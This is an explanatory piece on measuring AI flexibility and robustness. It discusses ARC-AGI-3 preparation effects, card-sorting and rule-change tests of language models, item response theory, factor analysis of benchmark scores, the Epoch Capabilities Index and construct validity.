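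A company choosing a model to deploy should look at results from a harness like its own. The Standard harness helps compare models because it tests them all under the same conditions, but those conditions may suit some models better than others. In Faisal's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points on the Standard harness and by 2.5 points when each uses its own adapter.

### Preparing for the format

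Hiding the test games prevents developers from practising on them, but not from practising on similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* report calls practising on the exact test task-specific overfitting, and practising on similar games domain-specific overfitting. To demonstrate task-specific overfitting, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A purpose-built harness that researchers at Duke University developed using a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

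It is hard to tell from outside whether a system was trained for a particular kind of task. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and so could have trained it on similar games, but there is no proof that it did. Results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, give some indirect evidence. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning says these results are consistent with training on data from the genre, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

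Even if developers did prepare this way, the scores would still be informative. Practice on similar games can teach a model to try each key and look for a goal, but the model still has to discover the rules of a hidden game. In Chollet's terms, the preparation raises the priors and lowers the generalization difficulty without removing it. Human testers had never seen ARC-AGI-3 either, but many had presumably played other video games. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system can learn new grid games quickly, but much weaker evidence that the shop's returns assistant could work out what to do about a product recall.

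The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% may combine better learning with better preparation, and RHAE cannot separate the two because it counts only actions during the test. Evaluators could test the same models on unfamiliar games in a different format, as Ning did, to see whether the improvement carries over. They could also give more weight to the first scores on a new benchmark, before developers have had time to prepare for it. Such scores may be available soon, since Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

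## Measuring flexibility by how a system adjusts when the rules change

The ARC-AGI games test flexibility with tasks that are unfamiliar from the first move. Evaluators can also let a system learn a task and then change a rule or part of the environment. They record how far performance falls, how long it takes to recover and whether the system can still handle the old rule. Habits that scored well before the change now cause mistakes, so the system has to adapt to do well.

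### The fall, the recovery and what remains

An average over a whole test can hide a complete failure to adjust. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) used a task in which a player repeatedly chooses between two options. One pays out on 80% of tries and the other on 20%, and the odds swap after 50 tries. A program that nearly always repeats its last choice can predict most of what an adaptable player does, because that player also repeats its choices except around the swap. But when the program plays on its own, it keeps choosing the option that now pays out on only 20% of tries.

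The researchers found something similar in Centaur, a language model that another team had trained on people's choices in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than the general-purpose model Llama 3.1 70B did. But when Centaur made the choices itself, it adjusted less clearly after the swap, and in some runs it never switched.

A player that switches options after every unpaid try recovers from a swap almost at once, but between swaps it picks the better option only 80% of the time, because even that option fails to pay on one try in five. A player that waits for more evidence before switching can pick the better option nearly every time between swaps, but it takes longer to notice a swap. A good test therefore counts unnecessary switches as well as slow reactions.

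Suppose the shop shortens its return limit from 30 days to 14. Nobody rewrites the returns assistant's instructions, so it can learn of the change only from staff corrections. Before the change, assistants A and B both decided 90% of messages correctly. This table gives invented figures for the percentage each gets right in each batch of 100 messages afterwards.

| Batch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
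|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 70 | 72 | 74 | 76 | 78 | 80 | 82 | 84 | 86 | 88 |
| Assistant B | 40 | 65 | 85 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

If the evaluator reports the initial fall in accuracy, A looks more flexible, because it falls by 20 points and B falls by 50. If the evaluator reports recovery time, B looks more flexible, because it gets back to 85% in the third batch and A only in the ninth. The evaluator could instead count the extra mistakes each system makes compared with its old accuracy of 90%. Over ten batches, A makes 110 extra mistakes and B makes 80. B makes all of its 80 in the first three batches, when A makes 54. The totals are equal after five batches, so A is the better choice for a promotion that lasts three batches and B for a policy that lasts all year.

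These figures don't measure how well the assistants retain the old rule. If the 30-day limit returns, A might get 88% right in its first batch and B only 60%, because B lost the old limit when it learned the new one. Researchers who study lifelong learning, in which a system learns one task after another, call the effect of later learning on an earlier task backward transfer. Measured as the difference from the original 90%, backward transfer is −2 points for A and −30 for B.

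Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on a later task. If B needed three batches to learn the 14-day limit but only one to learn a later 21-day limit, learning the first might have helped it learn the second. The 21-day limit might also be easier to learn. To find out, the evaluator would have to test the 21-day limit on a copy of B that had never been given the 14-day one.

### The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test

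Psychologists have used the same design on people since the 1940s. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, four cards on the table show, for example, one red circle, two green triangles, three blue crosses and four yellow stars. The participant has to match each new card to one of these by an unstated rule, which may be colour, shape or number.

Suppose the first new card shows three green circles and the hidden rule is shape. The test then goes like this:

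1. The participant guesses that colour matters, puts the card with the green triangles and hears "wrong".
2. On the next card, the participant tries shape and hears "right".
3. After ten correct matches in a row, the tester changes the rule to number without saying so.
4. The participant sorts by shape again and hears "wrong". Nobody could have foreseen this mistake, but it is the signal to look for a new rule.

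A participant who keeps sorting by shape after the rule has changed makes perseveration errors. One who finds the new rule but drops it while it still works makes set-loss errors. Perseveration errors correspond to slow reactions in the two-option game, and set-loss errors correspond to false alarms. Namazova and colleagues report that Centaur made substantially more errors of both kinds than people do.

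A participant who never learns a rule cannot persist with it after it changes, so a low count of perseverative errors does not necessarily indicate flexibility. The number of rules completed shows whether the participant learned any.

### Two studies with opposite conclusions

In 2025, two teams gave versions of this test to language models and reached very different conclusions. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) reported that models that accept images as well as text matched or surpassed people under the right conditions. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) found every model tested far less accurate than people.

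| | Hao and colleagues | de Langis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, each in two sizes (7 to 72 billion parameters) |
| Cards shown as | Images or text | Text |
| Answers | Direct, or after step-by-step reasoning | Direct |
| Prompts | One for each combination of card format and answer style, run ten times | 30 versions, from three wordings and ten layouts |
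| Length | 64 cards | 102 cards |
| Rule changes | After ten correct answers in a row | After 10 to 15 cards, whatever the answers |
| Main score | Rules completed | Share of cards sorted correctly |
| Human comparison | 30 healthy adults on the same test | About 77% correct, estimated from a 1997 study |

The different scores make the results hard to compare, but Hao and colleagues also published the number of errors, which gives the share of cards sorted correctly. The ranges in the next table cover their three models.

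| Condition | Average rules completed | Cards sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, images | 0.1–0.2 | 35–57% |
| Direct answers, text | 0.3–0.5 | 37–39% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, images | 2.5–4.8 | 69–85% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, text | 4.6–5.0 | 84–87% |
| People | 4.7 | 85% |

The models that de Langis and colleagues tested worked from text and answered directly, and they sorted between 27% and 44% of cards correctly. Under those conditions, Hao and colleagues' models scored 37% to 39%, so the two sets of results agree quite well. The human-level scores come from conditions that de Langis and colleagues did not test.

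They deliberately left out step-by-step reasoning. They argue that the original test measures automatic behaviour, because people have to answer quickly and take about a second per card, and that a model that reasons at length is doing something else. That is a fair point about the psychology, but a company that lets its assistant reason before answering will want to know how well it does under those conditions. The disagreement is over what "flexibility" should mean here, and testing more models would not settle it. Reasoning also raised the cost of a run on text with Claude from $0.73 to $2.08.

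### What the scores conceal

Hao and colleagues' published averages imply that the model never completed a rule in 18 of the 30 direct-answer runs on text. In their version, the rule changes only after ten correct answers in a row, so those runs never reached a change and can't show whether the model would have adjusted. In the other 12 runs, the model completed one rule but never a second. It made about 31 perseveration errors per run on the 45 to 52 cards that typically remained, so it mostly kept using the old rule.

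A low perseveration count can be a sign of poor performance. Gemini, answering directly from images, averaged 1.7 perseverative errors, compared with 6.9 for people. But it completed a rule in only one of ten runs and made 40 other errors per run.

The choice of main score can also reverse a comparison. When answering directly, Claude sorted more cards correctly from images (57%) than from text (39%), but it completed a rule in only one of ten image runs, compared with five of ten text runs. With images, it often sorted five or more cards correctly in a row and then made an error, which resets the count to zero.

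De Langis and colleagues avoided runs without a rule change by using a fixed schedule, which put every model through all the changes. The models they tested did not improve as a rule stayed in force longer. Between 31% and 50% of answers followed the previous rule, but this overstates how much the models persisted with it. When each rule points to a different card, a model guessing at random will pick the old rule's card a quarter of the time.

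The schedule also used each rule twice, which gives some evidence about retention. Models tended to do worse the second time on the number and shape rules. But every model's accuracy fell as the conversation went on, so the cause could be the length of the conversation rather than the loss of a particular rule.

The prompts may have contributed to the low scores. De Langis and colleagues write that the instructions include notice that the rule will change, but only one of the three wordings in their appendix does. A worked example meant to show sorting by number is also wrong as printed, because it matches two yellow triangles with four green triangles, which is sorting by shape. If the models received that text, it misled them about one of the three rules. The size of any effect is unknown. Hao and colleagues used different prompts, and their models did about as badly when they answered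 directly.

The instructions affected the scores even of models that reasoned. Hao and colleagues told the models that the rule would never combine two features. Without that sentence, the average number of completed rules fell from 4.8 to 2.6 for Gemini, from 4.6 to 3.5 for GPT-4o and from 5.0 to 4.7 for Claude. Leaving it out could presumably mislead people too, but the study did not test people without it.

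The two studies also don't show whether the six open models would reach human level if they reasoned first. These models differ from Hao and colleagues' in size and training, and nobody ran both groups on the same version of the test. Some models may also have recognised the test, since psychologists have written about it for decades. Hao and colleagues tried to rule out memorisation with a version about alien planets, in which orbits, atmospheres and moons replaced shapes, colours and numbers. The results hardly changed, so the models are unlikely to have relied on memorised cards. But a model could still recognise the pattern of a hidden rule that changes after a run of correct answers, in which case its score would partly reflect familiarity with the test.

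### Ten newer models and eleven people

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with reasoning switched on. They required only five correct answers in a row to complete a rule. If a participant needs g cards to do that, the score for the rule is

S = 5/g,

and an unfinished rule scores zero. Someone who needs seven cards therefore scores 0.71. The test score is the average over six rules in the easy version, or eight in a hard version that adds background colour as a fourth feature. After a change, even a perfect reasoner will normally lose at least one card, which limits the score for that rule to 5/6, or 0.83.

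The best models matched or exceeded the human range on text. They did less well on images, as in Hao and colleagues' study. Weaker models made most of their image errors after finding the right rule, either by drifting away from it or by returning to a rule the feedback had already excluded. Automatic notes on the current state of the test seemed to help with the hard image version, although the evidence is borderline (p = 0.052).

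How models compare with people depends on whether the people had a full record of earlier cards and feedback, which the models always had. Eleven people averaged 0.782 without the record and 0.838 with it, so a model that scored 0.80 would beat the human average only when people had to rely on memory. Eleven participants aged 18 to 29 are also a weak basis for a human standard.

Across the ten models, scores on the hard text version of the card test correlated only weakly (0.24) with scores on a benchmark of how well models cope when a conversation moves from one task to another. With so few models, this correlation is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.50).

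The study also doesn't establish the card test's repeatability in people, meaning how closely someone's scores would agree if they took it again. Haznitrama and colleagues report a repeatability of 0.738, where 1 is perfect agreement, only for their spatial memory test, which people took three times. Each person took each version of the card test only once without the record and once with it. The researchers cite work by Kopp and colleagues on the card test's reliability in clinical practice, but don't report its figures.

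The card test is hard to repeat on people because once someone has found out that the rule changes, they will expect it to change next time. A language model that keeps no memory between conversations can take the test a hundred times without learning this, so repeatability is much easier to measure. Haznitrama and colleagues ran each model three times on each version, and Hao and colleagues ten times. That is enough to notice large differences between runs but not to estimate small ones.

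### The Adaptability Delta

Businesses are more likely to ask how an agent will cope with a new kind of work than how well it sorts cards. AlShikh, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents*, propose a metric for this called the Adaptability Delta. The evaluator gives an agent 50 tasks from an unfamiliar field, first without examples (zero-shot) and then with three to five worked examples (few-shot). The metric is the difference in completion rate:

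Adaptability Delta = few-shot completion rate − zero-shot completion rate.

If an agent completes 60% of financial forecasting tasks without examples and 85% with them, its Adaptability Delta is 25 points.

AlShikh and colleagues, who work at the AI company Writer, generated their results with a program rather than by having agents carry out these tasks. The program used performance levels that the researchers had assigned to each type of agent, based on the literature and expert advice. It produced average gains of 27 points for a "hybrid" agent, 24 for one that relies on step-by-step reasoning and 17 for one that relies on tools. The paper lists the use of simulated results among its limitations.

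The uniform gains show how artificial the data are. The reasoning agent gains exactly 24 points in healthcare, finance, marketing, law and customer service, and the tool-based agent gains exactly 17 in all five. The hybrid agent gains 27 in three fields, and less in the other two only because its score reaches 100%. Its average across all five is 25.4 points, not the reported 27. Real agents tested on 50 tasks would vary by several points from chance alone. The results are therefore no evidence of which type of agent adapts best.

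The formula could still be useful with real data, but it has weaknesses. AlShikh and colleagues say that it measures how quickly and effectively an agent adapts, yet it includes neither time nor number of attempts. It also gives low scores to agents that need little help. The hybrid agent's smallest gain, 21 points, is in marketing, where its simulated completion rate rises from 79% to 100%. An agent that completed every task without examples would have an Adaptability Delta of zero.

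The metric also doesn't measure whether an agent can give up an old rule. Examples from a new field can help an agent without contradicting anything it was doing before, whereas the shop's assistant had to stop applying a limit that had always been right. To measure this, an evaluator could adapt the protocol by letting the agent get used to one set of rules, changing them, and recording the completion rate after each correction.

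## Inferring a hidden property from many test scores

Testing several returns assistants on past messages, rewordings, tool faults and changed rules produces many scores. Some of these scores probably rise and fall together because they depend on the same property. A latent-variable model is a statistical model that explains many observed scores by a few unobserved quantities. In principle, it can help show whether robustness is a separate property or whether robustness tests mostly reflect a system's general ability.

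### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, works with single questions, called items. Its two-parameter formula gives the chance that a system with ability θ answers an item correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. The discrimination a sets how steeply the chance of success rises as ability increases near that difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%.

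Suppose a system has ability 1 (the numbers here are invented). An easy item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, so a(θ − b) is 1 and the system's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. A hard item has difficulty 2 and discrimination 2, so a(θ − b) is −2 and the chance is 1/(1 + e^2), or 12%. A system with ability 2 would have chances of 88% and 50%, so the extra unit of ability adds 15 percentage points on the easy item and 38 on the hard one.

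A program estimates these quantities together by finding the values that make the observed right and wrong answers most likely. Because ability and difficulty share a scale, evaluators can compare systems that answered different items, as long as the sets of items overlap enough.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter, uses the formula a²P(1 − P) to calculate how much an answer reveals about ability. The result is 0.20 for the easy item and 0.42 for the hard one. The evaluator therefore learns about twice as much about this system from the hard item, even though the system usually gets it wrong. An adaptive test uses this calculation to pick each new item. The chapter cites work by Truong and colleagues in which decisions based on 50 well-chosen questions per benchmark were about as accurate as those based on a full evaluation.

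The formula gives each system only one ability, so it can't represent robustness separately. In the formula, fog makes a picture harder by the same amount for every system. Classifiers A and B did equally well on clear pictures, so the formula would predict roughly equal accuracy in fog, but A did far better there. The evaluator could give each classifier a second ability for foggy pictures, but with only one fog test, that ability would only restate the fog score.

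### What a correlation of 0.72 shows

Factor analysis looks for unobserved quantities, called factors, behind the correlations between tests. A loading is the strength of the link between a factor and a test. Suppose that a single factor f, general ability, loads 0.9 on an accuracy test and 0.8 on a robustness test. If f and both scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

accuracy score = 0.9f + e₁

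robustness score = 0.8f + e₂.

The errors e₁ and e₂ cover everything else that affects each score. If they are unrelated to f and to each other, the correlation between the scores is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

A correlation of 0.72 therefore neither supports nor rules out a separate robustness factor. General ability accounts for the whole correlation, but it explains only 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in the robustness score. The other 36% could come from luck, quirks of the test or real differences in robustness, and one robustness test can't separate these.

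A second robustness test would help. If it also loads 0.8 on general ability, the two robustness tests should correlate at 0.64. An observed correlation of 0.80 would suggest that they share something besides general ability. That might be robustness, or only the multiple-choice format that both tests use.

Evaluators also have to estimate the loadings from data. They need at least three tests to do this for one factor, because a single correlation of 0.72 between two tests fits loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 as well as 0.96 and 0.75. Exploratory factor analysis estimates every loading freely. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher first decides which factors may affect which tests, then checks how well that structure fits the data.

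Researchers have found different structures in language models' test scores. Across 29 models, Burnell and colleagues identified three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation across 591 models. The *ADELE technical blog* treats this disagreement as a sign that the data do not meet the preconditions for factor analysis, which include a wide enough range of tests.

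### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that summarises each AI system's benchmark results in one number. By September 2026, according to its *Included benchmarks*, the index covered 264 systems and 59 benchmarks. The scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, outside leaderboards and developers' reports. Epoch AI rescales them so that random guessing counts as zero, and adjusts for known errors in a benchmark's answers.

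Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The expected score depends on the system's capability, the benchmark's difficulty and the benchmark's slope, which corresponds to discrimination. In one example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. If a system's capability rises from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises by 20 points on WeirdML, from 39% to 59%, and by 47 points on ARC-AGI, from 25% to 72%.

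Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and reports every other system's score with a 90% interval. OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). These intervals overlap, so the order of the two systems is uncertain.

A single number can summarise a system's test scores fairly well because systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding, and 0.79 within a category. It also warns that a wide range of release dates inflates correlations, because systems released years apart differ on almost any task.

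Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the original method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used one number per system for simplicity, and acknowledge that it can't fully capture what a system can do. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation. The errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and some did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI examines what remains after removing the dominant dimension and calls it "Claudiness".

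Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and says that a value is meaningful only in comparison with other systems. A specialised system can score low even if it is very good in its own field. There are also separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these can't show which field is improving fastest, because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

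Epoch AI also does not present the index as a measure of robustness. When a system has several scores on a benchmark, for instance at different levels of reasoning effort, the index uses the highest. A system that scores 80% at every setting would therefore contribute the same number as one that scores between 40% and 80%. This is sensible for estimating a system's best performance, but it removes the variation that an evaluator of robustness would want to see.

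### Separating size from ability

Among children aged four to sixteen, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. A factor analysis that left out age might find a single factor behind both, which a researcher might call "general development". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, argues that applying factor models to language models leads to a similar mistake. Models with more parameters score higher on most tasks, but an ordinary factor model has no separate term for size. A factor that appears to be general ability may therefore largely reflect size.

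Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, training data or computing power. Ruan and colleagues developed a version that first reduces benchmark scores to a few capability estimates using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. Kearns points out that this step is like a factor model with every error set to zero. If a confusing answer format affects a benchmark's scores, that effect becomes part of the estimated capabilities.

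Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. In simplified form,

ability = w × log(size) + residual

adjusted score = sum of (loading × ability) + error.

Size affects the abilities, which affect the scores. The errors account for variation specific to each task. The weight w can differ between abilities. The adjustment subtracts the benefit of guessing and converts the result to log-odds. For example, a score of 70% on two-option questions becomes ln[(0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.70)], or about −0.41.

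Kearns used data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on Hugging Face. The thesis covers 4,395 language models and 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. Model size alone accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task. After Kearns removed the effect of size, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explained some of the agreement between tasks, but much of it remained. Size is also an incomplete measure of scale because it leaves out the amount of training data.

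Kearns fitted five factors in each version of the analysis. This table shows the two largest factors' share of the variation that all five explain.

| Statistical model | Largest factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factors, raw scores | 72% | 16% |
| Ordinary factors, adjusted scores | 41% | 37% |
| Structured model, adjusted scores | 41% | 36% |

The dominant 72% factor split in two when Kearns adjusted the scores, before adding size to the calculation. Kearns concludes that including size exposes the factor as an illusion, but the results are better evidence that linear factor models suit these scores poorly than that the factor was only size.

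Including size did improve the result on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. With the adjusted scores, the structured model's value was 218,743 and the ordinary model's was 222,038 (lower is better). The ordinary model did slightly better on measures of fit that do not make this trade-off, though both fitted well by the usual standards.

Kearns also tested prediction by hiding one task at a time, estimating each language model's abilities from the other 18 tasks, and using the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those abilities related to the hidden task. Kearns then predicted the top 20% of models' scores on that task. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for the method based on Ruan and colleagues' work and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model won on 12 of the 19 tasks, but its advantage over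 Ruan and colleagues' method was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the difference in average error came from one task about sequences of events.

None of the 19 tasks was a robustness test, so the thesis can't show whether robustness forms its own factor. An evaluator could test this by adding several kinds of perturbation to several of the tasks and including model size in the analysis. Without model size, an apparent robustness factor might only separate large models from small ones. This makes the method harder to use on leading commercial systems, because their developers seldom publish model sizes.

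### Profiles of abilities and demands

In *Metrics and Measurement Methods*, a talk at the NIST workshop, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2021) argued that an average score is useful for predicting performance only when new tasks resemble the tested ones and the conditions of use stay the same, which almost never happens. He suggested starting from what each task requires, describing both the task and the system with profiles on the same scales, and then comparing the two.

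Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues including Hernández-Orallo (2025) turned this idea into a working method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much a question demands of a system, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions. To get a system's profile, the researchers plotted its success rate against the level of each demand.

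In one example, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The predicted result is failure, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2. Comparing averages would suggest success, since the system's average ability is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25. A factor model that adds up abilities has a similar weakness, because a strength in one area can make up for a shortage in another even when the task needs both.

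This could be useful for flexibility. Suppose that an evaluator rates an ordinary kettle return at 2 for reasoning and 1 for unusualness, and the product recall at 3 and 5. An assistant with abilities of 4 and 2 should handle the ordinary return but not the recall. The profile also suggests why, since the assistant can reason well enough but can't cope with such an unfamiliar case. (These ratings are invented, and someone would still need to check that "unusual" means unfamiliar to this particular assistant.)

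Across 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depended mostly on size, while reasoning before answering improved scores for logic, abstraction and understanding other people's minds. Their demand ratings predicted success on individual questions better than predictors based on the text alone, especially for new tasks and benchmarks. However, the best predictions came from a separate program trained on the ratings and past results, not from comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands. *Scales++* (2025) chooses small sets of test questions using the same kind of ratings, which makes evaluation cheaper.

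The profiles are less suited to measuring robustness. Two wordings of the same question will probably get the same ratings, so comparing profiles predicts the same result for both and can't explain why a language model gets one right and the other wrong. Zhou and colleagues say others can add new scales, but to rate questions for misleading wording, raters would have to recognise which wordings mislead a system.

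### Related systems and hand-picked names

The 4,395 language models in Kearns's study are less varied than their number suggests. The full leaderboard had 64 distinct architectures, and many entries were modified copies of others. Copies of the same model tend to share strengths and weaknesses, so counting each as an independent case makes the results look more certain than they are. Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 leaderboard models to 591, partly to remove such near-duplicates. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) instead accounts for these relationships in its analysis by allowing for differences between model families.

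Factor analysis is also unreliable when it includes too few systems. Burnell and colleagues had scores on 34 tasks from only 29 language models, and the three factors they found fitted the data poorly. Robustness studies of agents often include about a dozen systems, which is too few to distinguish a real robustness factor from a chance pattern in the scores.

The results also depend on which systems developers release. If a company releases only models that do well on both coding and maths, the two skills may be less strongly correlated among the released models than among all the models it trained.

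Researchers also have to choose names for the factors. Kearns describes one factor as involving reasoning and an intuitive grasp of meaning, because its loadings are high on tasks about sarcasm, humorous names and causes. Someone else might call the same factor knowledge of everyday English. An exploratory analysis can also redistribute the loadings among its factors without changing how well they fit the data, and the new loadings can suggest different names. Kearns recommends that future studies specify the factors in advance. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) take this confirmatory approach in *AI Cartography*, using more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. This makes it harder to invent a name after seeing the results, but researchers still need evidence that the name is valid.

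### Cause or summary

Researchers disagree about whether a factor represents something inside a system that causes its scores or only summarizes them. Zhou and colleagues say their profiles allow causal explanations. Kearns says observational data can't support a causal claim. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that in psychology, "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities, not simply how many abilities someone has.

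The 0.72 correlation between the accuracy test and the robustness test could come from a single ability that both tests draw on, or from developers with more money improving several unrelated skills at once. The same factor model would fit in both cases, so the correlations alone can't distinguish between them.

A summary may be enough for a buyer who only wants to compare existing systems, but a developer needs to know what causes the scores. If one underlying robustness produces the scores on many tests, training that strengthens it should raise all those scores. If the factor is only a summary, training for one test may leave the other scores unchanged.

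Researchers can tell these apart by experiment. Among the image classifiers that Taori and colleagues studied, those that coped better with changes in brightness also tended to cope better with newly collected pictures, but training classifiers to handle brightness changes did little to help them cope with new pictures.

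## Testing whether a proxy measures what its name says

Evaluators cannot check a robustness test against a measure known to be accurate, as they could with a new thermometer, because every available measure of robustness is itself a proxy. If two robustness tests rank the same assistants differently, nobody can look up the true ranking to find out which test is wrong.

A score called "robustness" needs evidence that it measures robustness, just as a statistical factor needs evidence for the name it is given. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the latent property it is named after. No single comparison can establish construct validity, so evaluators have to combine several kinds of indirect evidence.

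### Five kinds of evidence

Suppose an evaluator rewords past messages to the returns assistant and scores the assistant's robustness as the share of its accuracy that it keeps on the reworded messages. The evaluator could then make these checks.

| Evidence | What the evaluator checks | A result that would count against the name |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the rewordings cover the ways customers write | Many customers switch languages halfway through, but no test message does |
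| Criterion | Whether the score agrees with a result that matters in its own right | Assistants with high scores make as many mistakes with live customers as the others |
| Convergent | Whether the score rises and falls with other measures of robustness | Assistants that cope with rewording do no better than others with typing errors |
| Discriminant | Whether the score differs from measures of other properties | The score ranks assistants exactly as ordinary accuracy does |
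| Repeatability | Whether a second run gives a similar score | The same assistant scores 0.95 on Monday and 0.80 on Tuesday |

The same checks apply to flexibility. For instance, ARC-AGI-3 contains only grid games, so its content gives little support to claims about flexibility in office work.

Checking a test's content depends on judgement, but evaluators can at least count what the test covers. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a study that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to make things up, 31.2% concerned the reliability of its performance, and none concerned evading human oversight.

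Criterion evidence is concurrent when evaluators compare a proxy's score with an accepted measure taken at the same time, and predictive when they compare it with later results. Robustness has no accepted measure, so evaluators mostly need predictive evidence, which takes longer to collect.

Repeatability is the easiest property to check, but it can be low for a robustness score calculated as the drop from baseline to perturbed performance, even when both of those scores are quite precise. Suppose that baseline and perturbed scores each have a variance of 1 across a group of systems, that chance accounts for 0.1 of each variance, and that the two scores correlate at 0.8. Each score then has a repeatability of 0.9. The variance of the drop is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, and chance contributes 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 of that. Half of the variance in the drop is therefore noise, so its repeatability is only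 0.5. More test questions would reduce the noise.

High repeatability doesn't show that a test measures the right thing, because an assistant that says yes to every customer would get the same score every time.

### Two properties and two methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to examine convergent and discriminant evidence together. In their multitrait-multimethod matrix, researchers measure several properties with the same set of methods and put all the correlations in one table.

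In an invented example, an evaluator measures the robustness and flexibility of 50 systems, first with multiple-choice questions and then with agent tasks. The robustness tests reword the instructions, and the flexibility tests change a rule partway through. The figures on the diagonal are repeatabilities.

| | Robustness, questions | Flexibility, questions | Robustness, agent tasks | Flexibility, agent tasks |
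|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, questions | 0.90 | | | |
| Flexibility, questions | 0.80 | 0.90 | | |
| Robustness, agent tasks | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 | |
| Flexibility, agent tasks | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

One robustness test uses multiple-choice questions and the other uses agent tasks, and their scores correlate at only 0.30. The multiple-choice robustness test correlates at 0.80 with a flexibility test that also uses multiple-choice questions. Its scores therefore account for 64% of the variation in flexibility scores but only 9% of the variation in scores on the other robustness test. If it measured robustness, it should correlate more strongly with the other robustness test than with the flexibility test.

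If the two robustness tests measured the same thing and differed only by random error, they would correlate at about 0.90, so random error alone can't explain the low correlation.

A simple factor model reproduces the whole table. In this model, 60% of the variation in each score comes from the method, 20% from something that all four tests share, 10% from the named property and 10% from chance. Two robustness tests with different methods then correlate at 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, and two tests of different properties with the same method correlate at 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80. If this model is right, only 10% of the variation in the robustness score is specific to robustness, while 60% reflects how well a system handles multiple-choice questions.

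Coping with reworded questions and coping with reworded tasks may be different kinds of robustness. If so, neither score should be called simply "robustness", and the 0.80 would still need an explanation. The table also can't show which of the two robustness tests is worse.

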